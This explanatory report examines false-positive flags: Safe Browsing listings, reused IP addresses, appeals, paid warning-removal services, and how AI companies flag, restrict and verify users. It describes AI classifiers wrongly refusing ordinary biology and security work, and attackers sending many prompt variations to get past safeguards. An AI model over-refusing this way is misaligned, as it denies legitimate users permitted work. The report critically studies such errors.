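If Google removes a mistaken listing of the choir's site, a company that copied the listing may keep blocking the site. The choir would have to find each copy and complain about it separately. Some scanners are slow to remove outdated flags. The 2022 study found that Fortinet and Webroot still flagged an address that no longer existed.

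Copies also make an error look better supported than it is. For IOBHunter, Liu and colleagues followed their company's practice of treating flags from more than five VirusTotal scanners as solid evidence that a site is malicious. At least one of Kaspersky's harmless files would have exceeded that threshold. A reviewer who sees 14 flags may reject a valid complaint without realising that 13 were copied from the first.

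Copying is far from universal, though. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) compared three freely available blocklists in June 2025. Two of them shared 55,451 domain names, but only 665 names were on all three. An error on one of those lists usually wouldn't be on the others.

### When a listed address passes to someone else

Some flags are right about an address but wrong about the person using it. This often happens with IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. Many providers assign one address to several households or move addresses between customers. If a spammer gets an address listed, the next customer to receive it inherits the listing.

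Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, measured how often blocklists include shared or reassigned addresses. They found shared addresses by contacting users of BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and looking for addresses with several active users at once. They found reassigned addresses by using logs from small measuring devices in people's homes to identify blocks of addresses in which a device got a new address about once a day. They then checked 151 public blocklists for both kinds over 83 days in 2019 and 2020.

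The study found 29,700 shared addresses and 22,700 reassigned ones. Most of the shared addresses had only two detectable users, but one had 78. The true numbers are probably higher, because the method counts only BitTorrent users and covers only places with a measuring device.

Reassigned addresses left the lists after three days on average, compared with nine days for all listed addresses. Three days is still too long if an address changes hands every day, because the listing blocks the spammer for one day and other people for two. Some addresses stayed listed for all 44 days of the longer observation period, so their listings may have lasted much longer.

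Unlike the owner of a hacked website, an innocent user who inherits a blocklisted IP address has no malicious code to remove, so they can do little to end the problem. APNIC's *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020) notes that Cloudflare, whose network protects a large number of websites, advises people in this position to get a new address. For some users that is impossible or too expensive.

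Domains also change hands. A few of the customers who complained to Liu and colleagues' company did so because a flagged domain had expired or had a new owner.

### Errors that hit many sites at once

Google has made several mistakes that each affected many sites on the same day. In the most extreme case, in January 2009, its search engine labeled almost every result "This site may harm your computer." The Los Angeles Times' *Google mistakenly warns that search results 'may harm your computer'* (2009) reported that Google blamed human error in updating a list of harmful sites. According to eWeek's *Human Error Caused Google Glitch*, someone had added "/" to the list, which matches every web address. Google's engineers noticed quickly and restored the previous version.

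The most recent case involved Blogger, Google's free blogging service. On the evening of 4 August 2026, owners began receiving emails saying their blogs had broken its malware policy. PPC Land's *Blogger owners face 89 day deletion clock as Google malware flags misfire* (2026) describes blogs 12 and 18 years old that Google locked that day. Owners who checked Safe Browsing and Search Console found no problems, so the flags seem to have come from Blogger's own system. Google said the next day that a bug had wrongly flagged some blogs for "less than a day".

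Google has not said how many blogs the bug affected. TechRadar's *Google Blogger locks out thousands of users after malware false positive* reported that more than 500 people had marked a forum post to say they had the same problem. The effects also outlasted the flags. Owners described gaps of roughly 24 hours before their blogs returned. *Google Restores Blogger Sites After Malware False Positives* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that Google was still restoring blogs on 6 August.

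| Date | What Google flagged by mistake | How long the error lasted |
|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | Almost every search result | About 40 minutes for each user |
| March 2013 | Hosting providers with some infected customers | Up to a day |
| September 2025 | All of one small hosting company's domain | About six hours |
| August 2026 | At least several hundred blogs | Less than a day, plus time to restore them |

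All four errors ended within about a day, whereas half of the complaints to the security company came after more than 120 days. Part of the difference may be due to which errors become known. But Google probably also fixed these errors faster because hundreds of people complained at once and each error had a single cause, so it could correct every affected site together. Several Blogger owners got their blogs back without appealing.

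Even a large number of errors can go unnoticed if they build up one at a time. When Google first rechecked its malware list, in 2008, it removed 115,000 outdated entries, far more than the number of blogs known to have been locked in 2026. The outdated entries had built up because each one affected a different owner and no sudden change alerted Google.

Isolated errors probably add up to far more time than mass errors. Half of the accepted complaints to the security company would be about 60,000 domains. If each was listed for at least 120 days, the total is more than 7 million days. If the Blogger bug had locked 200,000 blogs for a full day, far more than anyone reported, the total would have been 200,000 days, less than 3 percent as much. The harm per day differs, because a locked blog disappears for everyone while the firewall blocks a site only for the company's customers, and some of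 the domains were dangerous for part of the time. Even so, the errors that make the news are probably a small part of the problem.

### What wrong flags cost

A flag can turn visitors away from a site before they reach the warning page. Google's search engine normally labeled results that led to unsafe sites. In April 2013, an error stopped the labels from appearing for a time, although people who clicked still met a full-page warning. Views of the warning page rose by 31 percent, which gives some idea of how many visitors the labels normally turned away.

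Presumably, the labels had been stopping those extra people from clicking. If so, about 31 of every 131 people who would otherwise have tried to visit a flagged site gave up at the search results. The share would be higher among people who came from a search, because the total also includes visitors who arrived in other ways. The estimate is rough because criminals were infecting many more sites than usual that month, which would also have increased the number of warnings.

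If the site is harmless, the visitors it loses might otherwise have told its owner about the warning. A singer who sees the label in the search results and skips the choir's website may never phone the treasurer about it.

There is less evidence on how much money these lost visits cost. Liu and colleagues say that wrong flags occasionally caused financial losses for the security company's customers, but they give no amounts. In about 19,000 of the accepted complaints they studied, or 16 percent, the customer said they had a legitimate use for the domain. Some couldn't exchange emails with it because of the flag, and in one case office phones couldn't connect to the system that carried their calls.

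The evidence from the Blogger owners is anecdotal, but it shows that the harm from a long-lasting error can increase suddenly. SC Media's *Google mistakenly locks hundreds of Blogger websites* reports that locked-out owners could not manage their posts or settings and faced permanent deletion within about three months if they did not appeal. One owner feared losing thousands of posts, but they came back the next day. If Google wrongly locked a single blog whose owner rarely read email, the error might go unnoticed until after the deadline, and years of work could be deleted.

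Visitors lose access to a harmless site, which is usually a minor inconvenience, but they may also lose some protection. A company that adds a wrongly blocked site to its allowlist will get no warning if attackers later hack the site. Fear of false positives may also lead some organisations to avoid this kind of protection altogether. Liu and colleagues describe it as one of the main obstacles to adopting systems that detect malicious domains. A mistaken warning may also make people more likely to click through the next one, though neither the firewall study nor the one on reassigned addresses measured that.

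Network operators seem willing to use blocklists they know are imperfect. Ramanathan and colleagues surveyed 65 operators and found that 85 percent used blocklists and 59 percent used them to block traffic directly. Of the 34 who answered questions about reused addresses, 76 percent thought reuse made the lists less accurate. Operators may tolerate the errors because they get most of the benefit of blocking an attacker, and a mistaken block mainly harms the person blocked.

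## How does a site get off the list, and can attackers abuse the process?

A site normally leaves the Safe Browsing list when Google checks it again and finds nothing dangerous. Google starts some of these checks itself and runs others when site owners appeal. In 2014 and 2015, nearly every owner of a hijacked site who appealed eventually got the warning removed, but fewer than a third of owners appealed. Attackers file false appeals too, and at least one service advertises help getting warnings removed. Nobody has published good evidence on how often these attempts succeed.

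### Rescans and appeals

According to Li and colleagues, a listed site in 2014 and 2015 became eligible for an automatic rescan 14 days after its previous scan. If the scanner no longer found the problem, Google removed the flag. An owner who cleaned up just after a scan had to wait about two weeks for the next one. If owners cleaned up at random times, the average wait was at least a week. Google may use a different interval now.

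An appeal is usually faster. The owner proves in Search Console that they own the site, removes the harmful content, fixes the weakness that let the attacker in, and requests a review with a short description of the repair. According to Google's *Request a review*, a review takes about a day for phishing and a few days for malware. It can take several weeks if attackers filled the site with spam, because a person may have to investigate. If the site passes, the warnings disappear within 72 hours. Google's general estimate is a few days to a few weeks, so owners can't count on the shorter times.

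In the earlier example, Google listed the choir's hijacked site on 3 June, and the choir deleted the fake bank page on 5 June. With a 14-day interval, the first rescan could happen on 17 June. If the choir had asked for a review on 5 June, Google would probably have finished it by 6 June and lifted the warning by 9 June, at least eight days sooner. The difference is larger for an owner who misses something. If the choir had overlooked a second fake page until 18 June, the site would have failed the 17 June rescan, and the next would have been due on 1 July.

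The faster route takes some technical skill. Google recommends fetching pages with command-line tools to check that they are clean, so it lists knowledge of terminal commands among the things an owner needs. A page can look normal to its owner in a browser because attackers sometimes show their additions only to certain visitors. The choir's treasurer might well need to hire someone to do these checks.

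### What happened to hijacked sites

The study by Li and colleagues is more than ten years old but is still the main evidence on how removal works in practice. It covers 760,935 hijacking incidents over 11 months. Safe Browsing found 336,122 of them, on sites that attackers had altered to infect visitors' computers. The other 424,813 came from Search Quality, a separate Google system that looks for scams and tricks that push pages up the search results. Search Quality labels search results but doesn't trigger browser warnings, so the Safe Browsing figures matter more here.

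Across both systems, owners cleaned up 28 percent of hacked sites within two weeks, 41 percent within a month and 59.5 percent by the end of the study. The remaining 40.5 percent had been infected for a median of four months, and a tenth of those for more than eight months. Once an infection was a few months old, the chance that anyone would clean it up was close to zero.

This suggests that many of the links still on the list after 150 days in 2017 may have led to hacked sites that nobody repaired, in which case the warnings were correct throughout.

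Google counted a site as clean only when its own systems stopped finding a problem, so a harmless site that the scanner kept misjudging would appear in the data as an infection that the owner never fixed. Li and colleagues thought such cases were rare. They estimated that both systems had false positive rates "near zero", based on random samples of incidents that Google's analysts periodically checked by hand. They did not publish the sample size or the exact rate. A rate of 0.1 percent might reasonably count as near zero, but it would mean about 336 wrong Safe Browsing flags in the 11 months.

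False positives should also be more common among old entries than among new ones, because cleaning up a site removes a correct flag but may not remove a wrong one. Suppose one listing in 1,000 is wrong at the start and Google never clears it, while 59.5 percent of the correct listings end. About 405 correct listings and the wrong one remain, so the error rate rises from 0.1 percent to only about 0.25 percent. If the estimate from the manual checks was roughly right, most long-lasting listings of hijacked sites were not false positives, though some may have been out of date for up to a couple of weeks between scans.

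#### Few owners appealed, but most who did succeeded

Only 30.7 percent of the owners of sites flagged by Safe Browsing appealed. Of those, 98.7 percent eventually succeeded, and 86 percent of sites passed at the first attempt. Owners whose first appeal failed typically needed 22 hours in total to get through the process. At least 1 percent of owners needed five or more appeals.

The sites behind the 98.7 percent figure really had been hacked, and they passed because their owners had repaired them. Google had not reversed its original judgement, so the figure is not an overturn rate in the sense used here, or evidence that Google's flags were usually wrong. The high success rate shows that owners could generally tell when their sites were clean.

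Rescans cleared many of the other sites without any request from the owner. Li and colleagues had to leave 37.8 percent of sites out of one analysis because only an automatic rescan had confirmed that they were clean. Owners who never learn about the appeal process can still get off the list this way, although they have to wait longer.

#### Telling the owner made a large difference

Some owners had registered with Search Console before attackers hijacked their sites, so Google could email them examples of the infected pages. It did so for only 48 percent of the Safe Browsing incidents on registered sites, because whether it sent an email depended on which of its detectors had found the problem. This allowed a rough natural experiment comparing registered owners who got an email with those who did not.

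Among sites that left the list after an appeal, half were clean within three days if the owner had received a direct message, and within eight days if not. More importantly, 82.4 percent of Safe Browsing sites recovered when the owner received a direct message, compared with 54.6 percent when the only notices were browser warnings, search labels and an email to the contact listed in the domain's registration record.

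Any extra skill among owners who register with Search Console seems to explain little of the difference. Among Safe Browsing sites whose owners received no direct message, 28.4 percent of registered sites were clean after two weeks, compared with 24.3 percent of unregistered ones.

In *Helping webmasters re-secure their sites*, Google's own summary of the study, Thomas and Niu (2016) wrote that "the whole process takes a median of 3 days". That is too optimistic for site owners in general, because it leaves out every site that stayed hacked and every Safe Browsing site that recovered through a rescan. Thomas and Niu also quote an owner whose daily and weekly backups were both infected, and who gave up on repairs and rebuilt the site from scratch.

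Chinese-language sites provide further evidence that visibility matters. Safe Browsing had few users in China, so the owners of these sites and their visitors would rarely have seen a warning. Only 2.7 percent of unregistered Chinese sites flagged by Safe Browsing were clean after two weeks, compared with 22 to 30 percent for the other nine languages in the study. When Search Quality flagged Chinese sites, 20.1 percent were clean after two weeks, close to the rate for other languages, so Chinese owners weren't generally slower to respond.

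This supports the idea that flags last when the affected people can't see them. So does a survey by the anti-malware group StopBadware and the security company Commtouch, which Li and colleagues cite. Of more than 600 owners of hacked sites, 49 percent learned of the problem from a browser warning when they tried to visit their own site, and another 35 percent heard from someone else, such as a friend or their hosting company. Only 6 percent found it through their own monitoring.

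Popular sites were about three times as likely as unpopular sites to be clean within 14 days, because more visitors can report a problem. But fewer than 5 percent of the hijacked sites ranked among the million most popular.

### Why Google doesn't take an owner's word

Even an honest owner can be wrong about whether a site is safe. Attackers hijacked more than 12 percent of sites again within 30 days of a clean-up. The rate was 22.3 percent for sites flagged by Search Quality and 6.0 percent for those flagged by Safe Browsing. Owners often remove what the attacker added but don't fix the outdated software or change the stolen password that let the attacker in.

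For every 1,000 sites that Google Safe Browsing cleared, attackers hijacked about 60 again within 30 days, and 77 percent of those (about 46) within the first 15. Google could have protected visitors to those 46 sites by keeping every warning up for 15 days after a clean-up, but it would also have kept wrong warnings on the other 954. This seems like a bad trade if Google can detect new infections quickly, but a more reasonable one if it can't.

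Owners generally did not recover their sites faster with practice. Among sites hijacked more than once, 52.7 percent tended to take longer to recover each time, by a median of 9.7 days per incident. Another 36.1 percent got faster, by a median of 5.0 days. These changes may partly reflect how difficult each infection was to remove.

#### The repeat offender rule

Some dishonest owners follow Google's rules only until their sites pass a review. In 2016, Google introduced a rule against this practice, which 9to5Google attributed to a "small number of websites." Under the current rule, Google classifies a site as a "Repeat Offender" if its owner repeatedly switches between following and breaking the rules within a short time. Google emails the owner, who cannot request another review through Search Console for 30 days. When Google introduced the rule, it said the warnings would stay up during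 that period, Search Engine Journal reported.

In 2016, the rule applied only to sites whose owners deliberately posted harmful content, not to sites that attackers had repeatedly hacked. This exemption matters because a site that is hacked again after its owner cleans it also alternates between harmful and safe. Google's current wording does not include the exemption, though Google may still apply it. Google also does not define how short the "short window of time" is.

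The rule limits how often someone can try to fool a reviewer, but it doesn't stop an attacker from abandoning a listed domain and registering another, which is probably easier for most phishers.

#### False appeals and paid removal

Some criminals evidently think appeals are worth the effort. In *Lookalike Domains Expose the iPhone Theft Economy*, Le Touz and Puga (2026), researchers at the security company Infoblox, investigated a market in tools for unlocking stolen phones. The tools help thieves send the phone's owner a link to a fake Apple page that asks for the passcode. The researchers linked more than 10,000 domains to the trade and found that some of the tools automatically contest Safe Browsing blocks, using made-up stories about harmless websites.

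Most of the phishing domains were not on Safe Browsing when Le Touz and Puga looked. That might mean the appeals worked, but Safe Browsing misses most phishing pages anyway, so the result would be unsurprising even if every appeal had failed. Le Touz and Puga say it is difficult to tell how effective the appeals are.

In November, Infoblox followed up with *Dark Side of the PhaaS* (2026), which examined the paid services that support this trade. "PhaaS" is short for phishing as a service. Thieves can rent a phishing kit for as little as $35 a month, then pay separately for text messages, phone calls and checks on stolen devices. Infoblox also found a service that advertised reputation monitoring and help removing warnings, from about $80 per domain per month, according to Wes (2026) in *Who Pays to Clear a Phishing Warning?*, published by the security firm AlphaHunt.

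The price is more than twice the cheapest rent for the kit itself, which is some evidence of demand. Wes suggests that customers might pay because a replacement domain does nothing for links already sitting in people's inboxes. One unlocked phone can sell for hundreds of dollars, which would cover several months of fees.

But an advertisement is poor evidence that a service works, particularly in this market. Le Touz and Puga found sellers demanding large sums for a nonexistent secret method of unlocking the newest iPhones. The warning-removal service might also be fake. Neither Infoblox's findings nor Wes's article documents a case in which it removed a warning.

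The figures from 2014 and 2015 don't settle the question either. Li and colleagues left out sites that attackers had built themselves, so the 98.7 percent success rate doesn't measure how often attackers' appeals succeeded. Safe Browsing responded to appeals in those years by automatically rescanning the site, so an attacker probably had to get past the scanner and couldn't rely on a convincing story.

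Wes advises organisations not to lift their own block merely because an outside warning has disappeared. If a company's security team has confirmed that a page was phishing, the team should recheck the page when the warning disappears. It should also check whether it looked up that page or the whole domain, because a clean result for a domain does not establish that a particular page is safe. This is sensible protection against a fraudulent removal, but it also means a harmless site may remain blocked by some organisations after Google corrects its mistake.

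### When there was never anything to fix

The evidence on appeals comes almost entirely from sites that were once dangerous. Li and colleagues studied only sites that Google believed attackers had hijacked, and the manual checks suggest that Google was nearly always right. The study therefore provides little evidence about how the owner of a site that was never dangerous gets it off the list.

Suppose Google mistakenly lists the choir's real login page. When the choir requests a review, Google instructs it to confirm that it has cleaned the site and corrected the vulnerability, then to explain what it did. The choir has nothing to clean and so no repair to describe, though the treasurer could truthfully write that the page is a login form for singers who want sheet music.

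The Search Console report may not help much. Google's help page on security issues says that a report can list a problem without any example pages, and that an owner may be unable to reproduce the warning. In that case, Google tells the owner to treat the report as the "source of truth". This is good advice for a hacked site, because attackers often hide their changes from the owner, but it may lead the owner of a harmless site to search for malware that doesn't exist.

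A second request could make things worse. Google warns that asking for a review before fixing the problem can slow down the next review or get the site marked as a repeat offender, but the owner of a harmless site has nothing to fix. If the scanner also gives inconsistent verdicts, clearing the login page one week and flagging it the next, the site's record will look much like that of an attacker who removes harmful content before each review and restores it afterward.

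Google has a separate form for reporting that it has misclassified a page as phishing. The form also triggers a review of phishing pages that owners have cleaned, so it suits the choir's case, provided the treasurer finds it. Wes notes that the repeat offender policy still leaves a way to report an error while the owner can't request a review in Search Console.

It is less clear what happens to the report once Google receives it. In 2014 and 2015, an appeal to Safe Browsing led to an automatic rescan, while a person reviewed each appeal to Search Quality. If an error report also leads only to a rescan, the choir's unchanged page may well get the same result. Google may now handle error reports differently, but we can't tell from the quick review times or the old success rates.

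The process is a little easier for someone who buys a previously dangerous domain. Google tells new owners to fix any problems the report lists, then mention in the request that they recently acquired the site. The new owner did nothing wrong but can at least point to something that has changed.

### A weaker warning for less certain verdicts

Some owners of hijacked sites asked Google to notify them a week before putting up a warning. Li and colleagues pointed out that this would leave visitors at risk during that week, and that it could work only where Google could contact the owner directly. Google could also reduce the harm to owners by making the warning less severe when it is less sure that a site is dangerous.

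On 20 October 2026, Google introduced such a warning in Chrome. Rijo (2026), in *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users*, describes how Google now divides flagged sites into two groups:

| Google's label | Google's confidence | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | High | The existing full-page red warning |
| Suspicious | Lower | A pop-up, with the page dimmed behind it |

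Chrome labels a page suspicious if it has deceptive features that often appear on known malicious sites. The warning pop-up has one button for continuing to the page and another for marking it as safe, according to Pixel Magazine's *Chrome passa a avisar antes de entrares em sites suspeitos* (2026). Only people who have turned on Enhanced Protection, an optional mode with stronger checks, get the new warnings. Google said in 2025 that more than a billion Chrome users had turned it on.

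The softer warning is clearly an improvement for a harmless site that Google would otherwise have given a red one. The visitor can see that the choir's page exists and needs only one click to reach it. But Google has not said it will move any sites from the red warning to the softer one. It says the new design lets it "safely expand" its coverage and show more warnings, so many of the pages it labels suspicious would previously have had no warning.

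More harmless sites could therefore lose visitors, even though each loses fewer. Suppose the red warning turns away 95 percent of visitors and the softer one turns away 25 percent. If Google wrongly puts red warnings on 1,000 sites of equal size, the lost traffic equals all the traffic of 950 sites. If it then wrongly labels another 4,000 sites of that size suspicious, they lose as much traffic as 1,000 sites receive, and the total lost traffic roughly doubles. These numbers are invented, because Google hasn't published the share of visitors who turn back or the number of extra warnings it expects.

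The softer warning may also be harder for owners to discover. If the treasurer uses Chrome without Enhanced Protection, the choir's site will look normal on the treasurer's computer. Singers who see the pop-up can click past it and may not mention it. Rijo points out that Google's announcement does not explain how owners would learn that their pages had this label or how they could get a mistaken one reviewed. The button for marking a page as safe helps the person who clicks it, but whether it affects the warning for anyone else is unclear.

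Google could also use the softer warning for sites that it has just cleared. Attackers who hijacked a site again within a month mostly did so in the first 15 days. A pop-up during that period would give visitors some protection without blocking the 95 percent of sites that stayed clean. Google has not announced a plan to do this.

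## What do AI companies do after a flag, and how long does it last?

AI companies rarely say how long a restriction lasts. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, cuts off some business customers for seven days, but Anthropic and Google publish no length for a suspension or ban. The companies are more precise about how long they keep records, with limits ranging from 30 days to seven years.

A company may restrict the user, keep the flagged conversation and keep the classifier's score, each for a different length of time. Ruth, the veterinary nurse, might get her access back within days, while the company might still have her score on file in 2033.

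### How long companies restrict users

At Anthropic, the mildest consequence of a flag affects only that request, which the model refuses or a weaker model answers. Anthropic may also warn, suspend or ban users who break its rules, and it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its Transparency Hub. The hub gives no length for suspensions or bans, so a ban presumably lasts until an appeal succeeds. Anthropic does not say how long appeals take, only that its replies are slower than normal because of a recent launch. People banned for misuse can still log in to delete their accounts and export at least some of their data.

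Anthropic also warns companies whose products use its models through an API, the interface that lets software send requests to a model. It bases these warnings on violations across each company's whole API account. Violations by a few users can therefore lead to a warning for a company whose app thousands of others use properly.

OpenAI's rules vary by subject and product. Its *Cybersecurity checks* covers organisations that use its models through the API. If an organisation's traffic contains too much apparently suspicious security work, OpenAI may revoke its access to the model for seven days. A customer who thinks this is a mistake can ask support to end the restriction early. OpenAI acknowledges it may sometimes flag legitimate research because it is still calibrating the system.

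OpenAI can cut off a whole organisation over suspicious requests, including people who had nothing to do with them. To avoid this, an app can label each request with a *safety identifier*, a code that distinguishes the app's users without revealing their names. OpenAI can then cut off just one user, after a human review and warnings.

When OpenAI flags risky biology or chemistry requests, it first returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it stops the organisation's access. It does not say when access returns.

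The rule for individual users of an app is harsher. If OpenAI is highly confident that someone has violated its policy, it blocks that person's safety identifier from its models. It "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", which makes the block more final than anything in Safe Browsing. Suppose Ruth uses an assistant that a veterinary software company built on OpenAI's models. If OpenAI wrongly blocks her identifier because she asked about poisons, it can't reverse the error, even if she convinces OpenAI that she is a nurse. The software company could give her a new identifier, but OpenAI tells its customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

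OpenAI can restrict the whole account of someone who uses ChatGPT or its coding tool, Codex. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reported in April that after repeated flags, OpenAI sent all of an account's requests to an older model until the user joined a verification program or the restriction expired.

In June, OpenAI described a milder measure, temporary extra checks on an account that had sent a high volume of apparently risky requests. It could run these checks on every request from the account to certain models, even requests unrelated to security or biology. The checks slowed answers and could block them. New risky activity could extend the period, so OpenAI said there was "no single duration that applies to every account". Users could report a mistake with the thumbs-down button, but this did not immediately lift the checks.

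Extensions can make a short restriction very long. Suppose each wrong flag starts a restriction of *T* days, or restarts the clock if one is already running. If wrong flags arrive at random, at an average rate of *r* a day, then

average length of a restriction in days = (exp(*rT*) − 1) / *r*,

where exp is the exponential function. With a seven-day clock, someone who gets one wrong flag a week stays restricted for 12 days on average. With three a week, the average is 45 days, and with one a day it is three years. The seven days are invented, since OpenAI has not published the period, and its checks respond to a high volume of requests rather than to single flags. But the length would rise steeply under any rule of this kind, and the people it hurts most are those whose ordinary work looks like misuse. Anthropic's more sensitive filters have the same weakness.

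By late July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* no longer described the account-level checks. OpenAI may have dropped the checks or only the description. In August, Vaughan (2026) wrote in *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* that users had reported flags carrying over to unrelated sessions, but some of those reports may have been older.

#### Warnings and bans at OpenAI

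OpenAI says that a warning carries no restrictions by itself, but that further violations can lead to restrictions or permanent deactivation. A wrong warning therefore matters mostly if the user gets another. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes using Codex to build a tool that exports customer accounts between a company's own systems. Codex produced the code, and about a day later OpenAI sent a warning for cyber abuse. The developer appealed, and OpenAI upheld the warning without identifying the request that triggered it or the rule it was based on.

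This is only the developer's account, and the warning may have been justified. If it was wrong, the developer has no way of knowing how to avoid another one.

Users can appeal a deactivation through a link in OpenAI's notification email or an online form. OpenAI sets no deadline for deciding appeals. In another forum thread, *Account Deactivated*, a user who received a ban email on 5 June reports getting an automated rejection of their first appeal. OpenAI's support staff suggested appealing again and could not say how long the review might take.

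Errors that affect many accounts at once seem to end sooner, as they do on Safe Browsing. In June 2026, OpenAI wrongly suspended some accounts, shutting their owners out of ChatGPT and Codex. IsDown (2026), which tracks outages, recorded the incident as lasting 2.8 hours, though OpenAI was still finding more affected users on 5 June. The user in the forum thread may have been one of them.

#### Google

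Google's *Abuse monitoring* lists four possible steps against developers who use its Gemini models through the API: an email, temporary usage limits, a temporary suspension and permanent closure. Google does not say how long the temporary measures last. It reserves closure for serious violations, but closure can extend to other Google services, so someone flagged by mistake could lose much more than access to an AI model. Google provides an appeal link when it contacts a user about a suspension or closure.

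Google has a separate policy for its cloud customers. Staff may examine flagged prompts and ask the customer to explain them. If the customer doesn't address the problem, or if the abuse is severe or repeated, Google Cloud may suspend or terminate access, again with no stated length.

### How long companies keep the evidence

Anthropic normally deletes API customers' requests and answers within 30 days. According to its *How long do you store my organization's data?* page, it keeps business customers' flagged conversations for up to two years and the scores for up to seven, the same limits as for consumers. In 2024, Anthropic already kept scores for seven years across all its products, apparently whether or not it had flagged the conversation.

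Anthropic can therefore delete a conversation after two years and keep its score for another five. A reviewer who looked at Ruth's account in 2030 might see that a classifier had flagged her in 2026, but not that she had been asking about a cat. Nobody could check whether the flag was right. Google's 2008 rescans had the same limitation.

OpenAI normally keeps its API abuse-monitoring logs for a much shorter time, up to 30 days. The logs may contain the classifier's outputs as well as the conversation, so OpenAI normally deletes both together. It may keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. The exception for preventing harm could cover many flagged conversations, since those are the ones that look harmful.

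Google keeps Gemini API prompts and answers for 55 days, whether or not it has flagged them. On Google Cloud, it may store flagged prompts for up to 90 days, up from 30 days in its September 2025 policy. The limit is still 30 days for a version of Gemini 4 with looser restrictions on security work.

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI service. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee, told a customer that the service keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Customers can avoid this storage if Microsoft approves them for modified monitoring.

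Deleting prompts quickly can hurt users who were wrongly flagged. If Google permanently closes a developer's account and the developer appeals after two months, Google may already have deleted the prompts that would show the closure was a mistake.

Companies also keep these records because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations on a prompt, hoping one will work. Anthropic therefore keeps conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, even for many business customers whose data it normally would not store.

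An innocent user who is wrongly refused may behave a little like that attacker. In a published example of a refusal message, OpenAI advises people to try rephrasing their request if the flag seems wrong. If Ruth has to reword her antifreeze question four times, she ends up with four flags instead of one. A sensible reviewer would not mistake her for someone who had sent hundreds of variations, but an automatic count would include all four flags.

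### Errors that last as long as the classifier

A wrong refusal like Ruth's can keep happening even if the company stores nothing about it. It stops only when the company retrains the classifier, changes the score that triggers a refusal, or rewrites the rules.

A mistaken block can last days or months. Vaughan (2026) reports that a Codex release in July 2026 misjudged routine code uploads, and that OpenAI rolled it back within four days. People using Fable 5 were running into Anthropic's block on nearly all biology questions in June, and Anthropic didn't narrow it until August, so harmless questions could have gone to a weaker model for roughly two months.

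Some errors persist because the company accepts them. In OpenAI's example, a user wants to confirm that a security patch works and asks for code that exploits the publicly known flaw. GPT-5.5 blocks the request by default but helps users whom OpenAI has verified. If an unverified user is defending a system, the flag is a false positive by the definition used here, but OpenAI has little reason to correct it through training.

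OpenAI has also been calibrating its safeguards for some time. In February 2026, it warned that they might affect legitimate security work "while we calibrate our policies and classifiers", and its API documentation still contains a similar warning several models later.

New versions can introduce errors too. In July 2026, a researcher complained in *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?* that ChatGPT and Codex had become much less useful for biology since the release of GPT-5.6, with blocks on ordinary tasks such as debugging code and searching for papers. One complaint is weak evidence of a general problem, but users can't count on the next version to fix an error.

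Retraining has a big advantage over correcting a blocklist one entry at a time, because it fixes an error for everyone at once. But it does not necessarily undo the error's past effects. Anthropic's retention periods make no exception for flags that a newer classifier would not raise. If its old biology classifier wrongly recorded a violation in June, the record could still count against the user the following spring, even if the new classifier would allow the same question.

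It is hard to find out how long these errors usually last, because no public list records when each one was added and removed. Researchers could measure it by sending the same few hundred harmless questions every day and recording when refusals start and stop. They would need the company's permission, since repeated flagged questions could get their accounts restricted and spoil the results.

### Programs for verified professionals

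OpenAI and Anthropic lift certain restrictions for some professionals after checking who they are. Like adding a site to an allowlist, this prevents some future errors for one user but leaves the classifier unchanged for everyone else.

#### Security work

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels:

| Level | Example of permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
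| Defense Access | Analysing malware | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test an organisation's defences | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | None |

Individuals need a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. Applicants it rejects can try again after seven days.

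These targets have changed quickly. In an earlier version of the page, from October 2026, Anthropic aimed to reply within seven business days. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a much faster case, in which Claude blocked a researcher in the morning and Anthropic approved the researcher within three hours.

Approved users can still face wrong refusals. Approval changes only Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards, so the biology classifier still applies to a verified researcher who asks about toxins. Anthropic warns that it may also block some permitted security work. In an email to an applicant, published by Fintable (2026), Anthropic offered approved users a form for reporting suspected false positives and promised that staff would review the specific block. It still blocks some activities, such as developing ransomware, for all users.

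OpenAI's equivalent is called Daybreak. OpenAI normally offers individuals only the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. To qualify, they must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, prove their identity and use a physical security key. OpenAI gives no target for how long approval takes.

Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some older models, but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. A verified individual who wants fewer refusals therefore has to use an older model, which is similar to the downgrade that flags could bring in April.

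Verification also has errors. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher writes that Anthropic approved them instantly, while OpenAI turned them down even though its identity check had succeeded. Support staff told the researcher they couldn't escalate the case. In August, OpenAI didn't allow retries or appeals after a failed verification. It now allows another attempt in some cases, but support staff still can't override a decision.

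OpenAI has also apologised for a technical error in its verification process, after which it removed some Daybreak Blue users' access. They had to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

#### Biology

Biologists who work alone have fewer options. Only organisations can apply through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, and they must show that their research fits their institution's mission. OpenAI does not say how long approval takes. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a scientist who pays for ChatGPT complains that they cannot apply as an individual and that restrictions affect half of their work.

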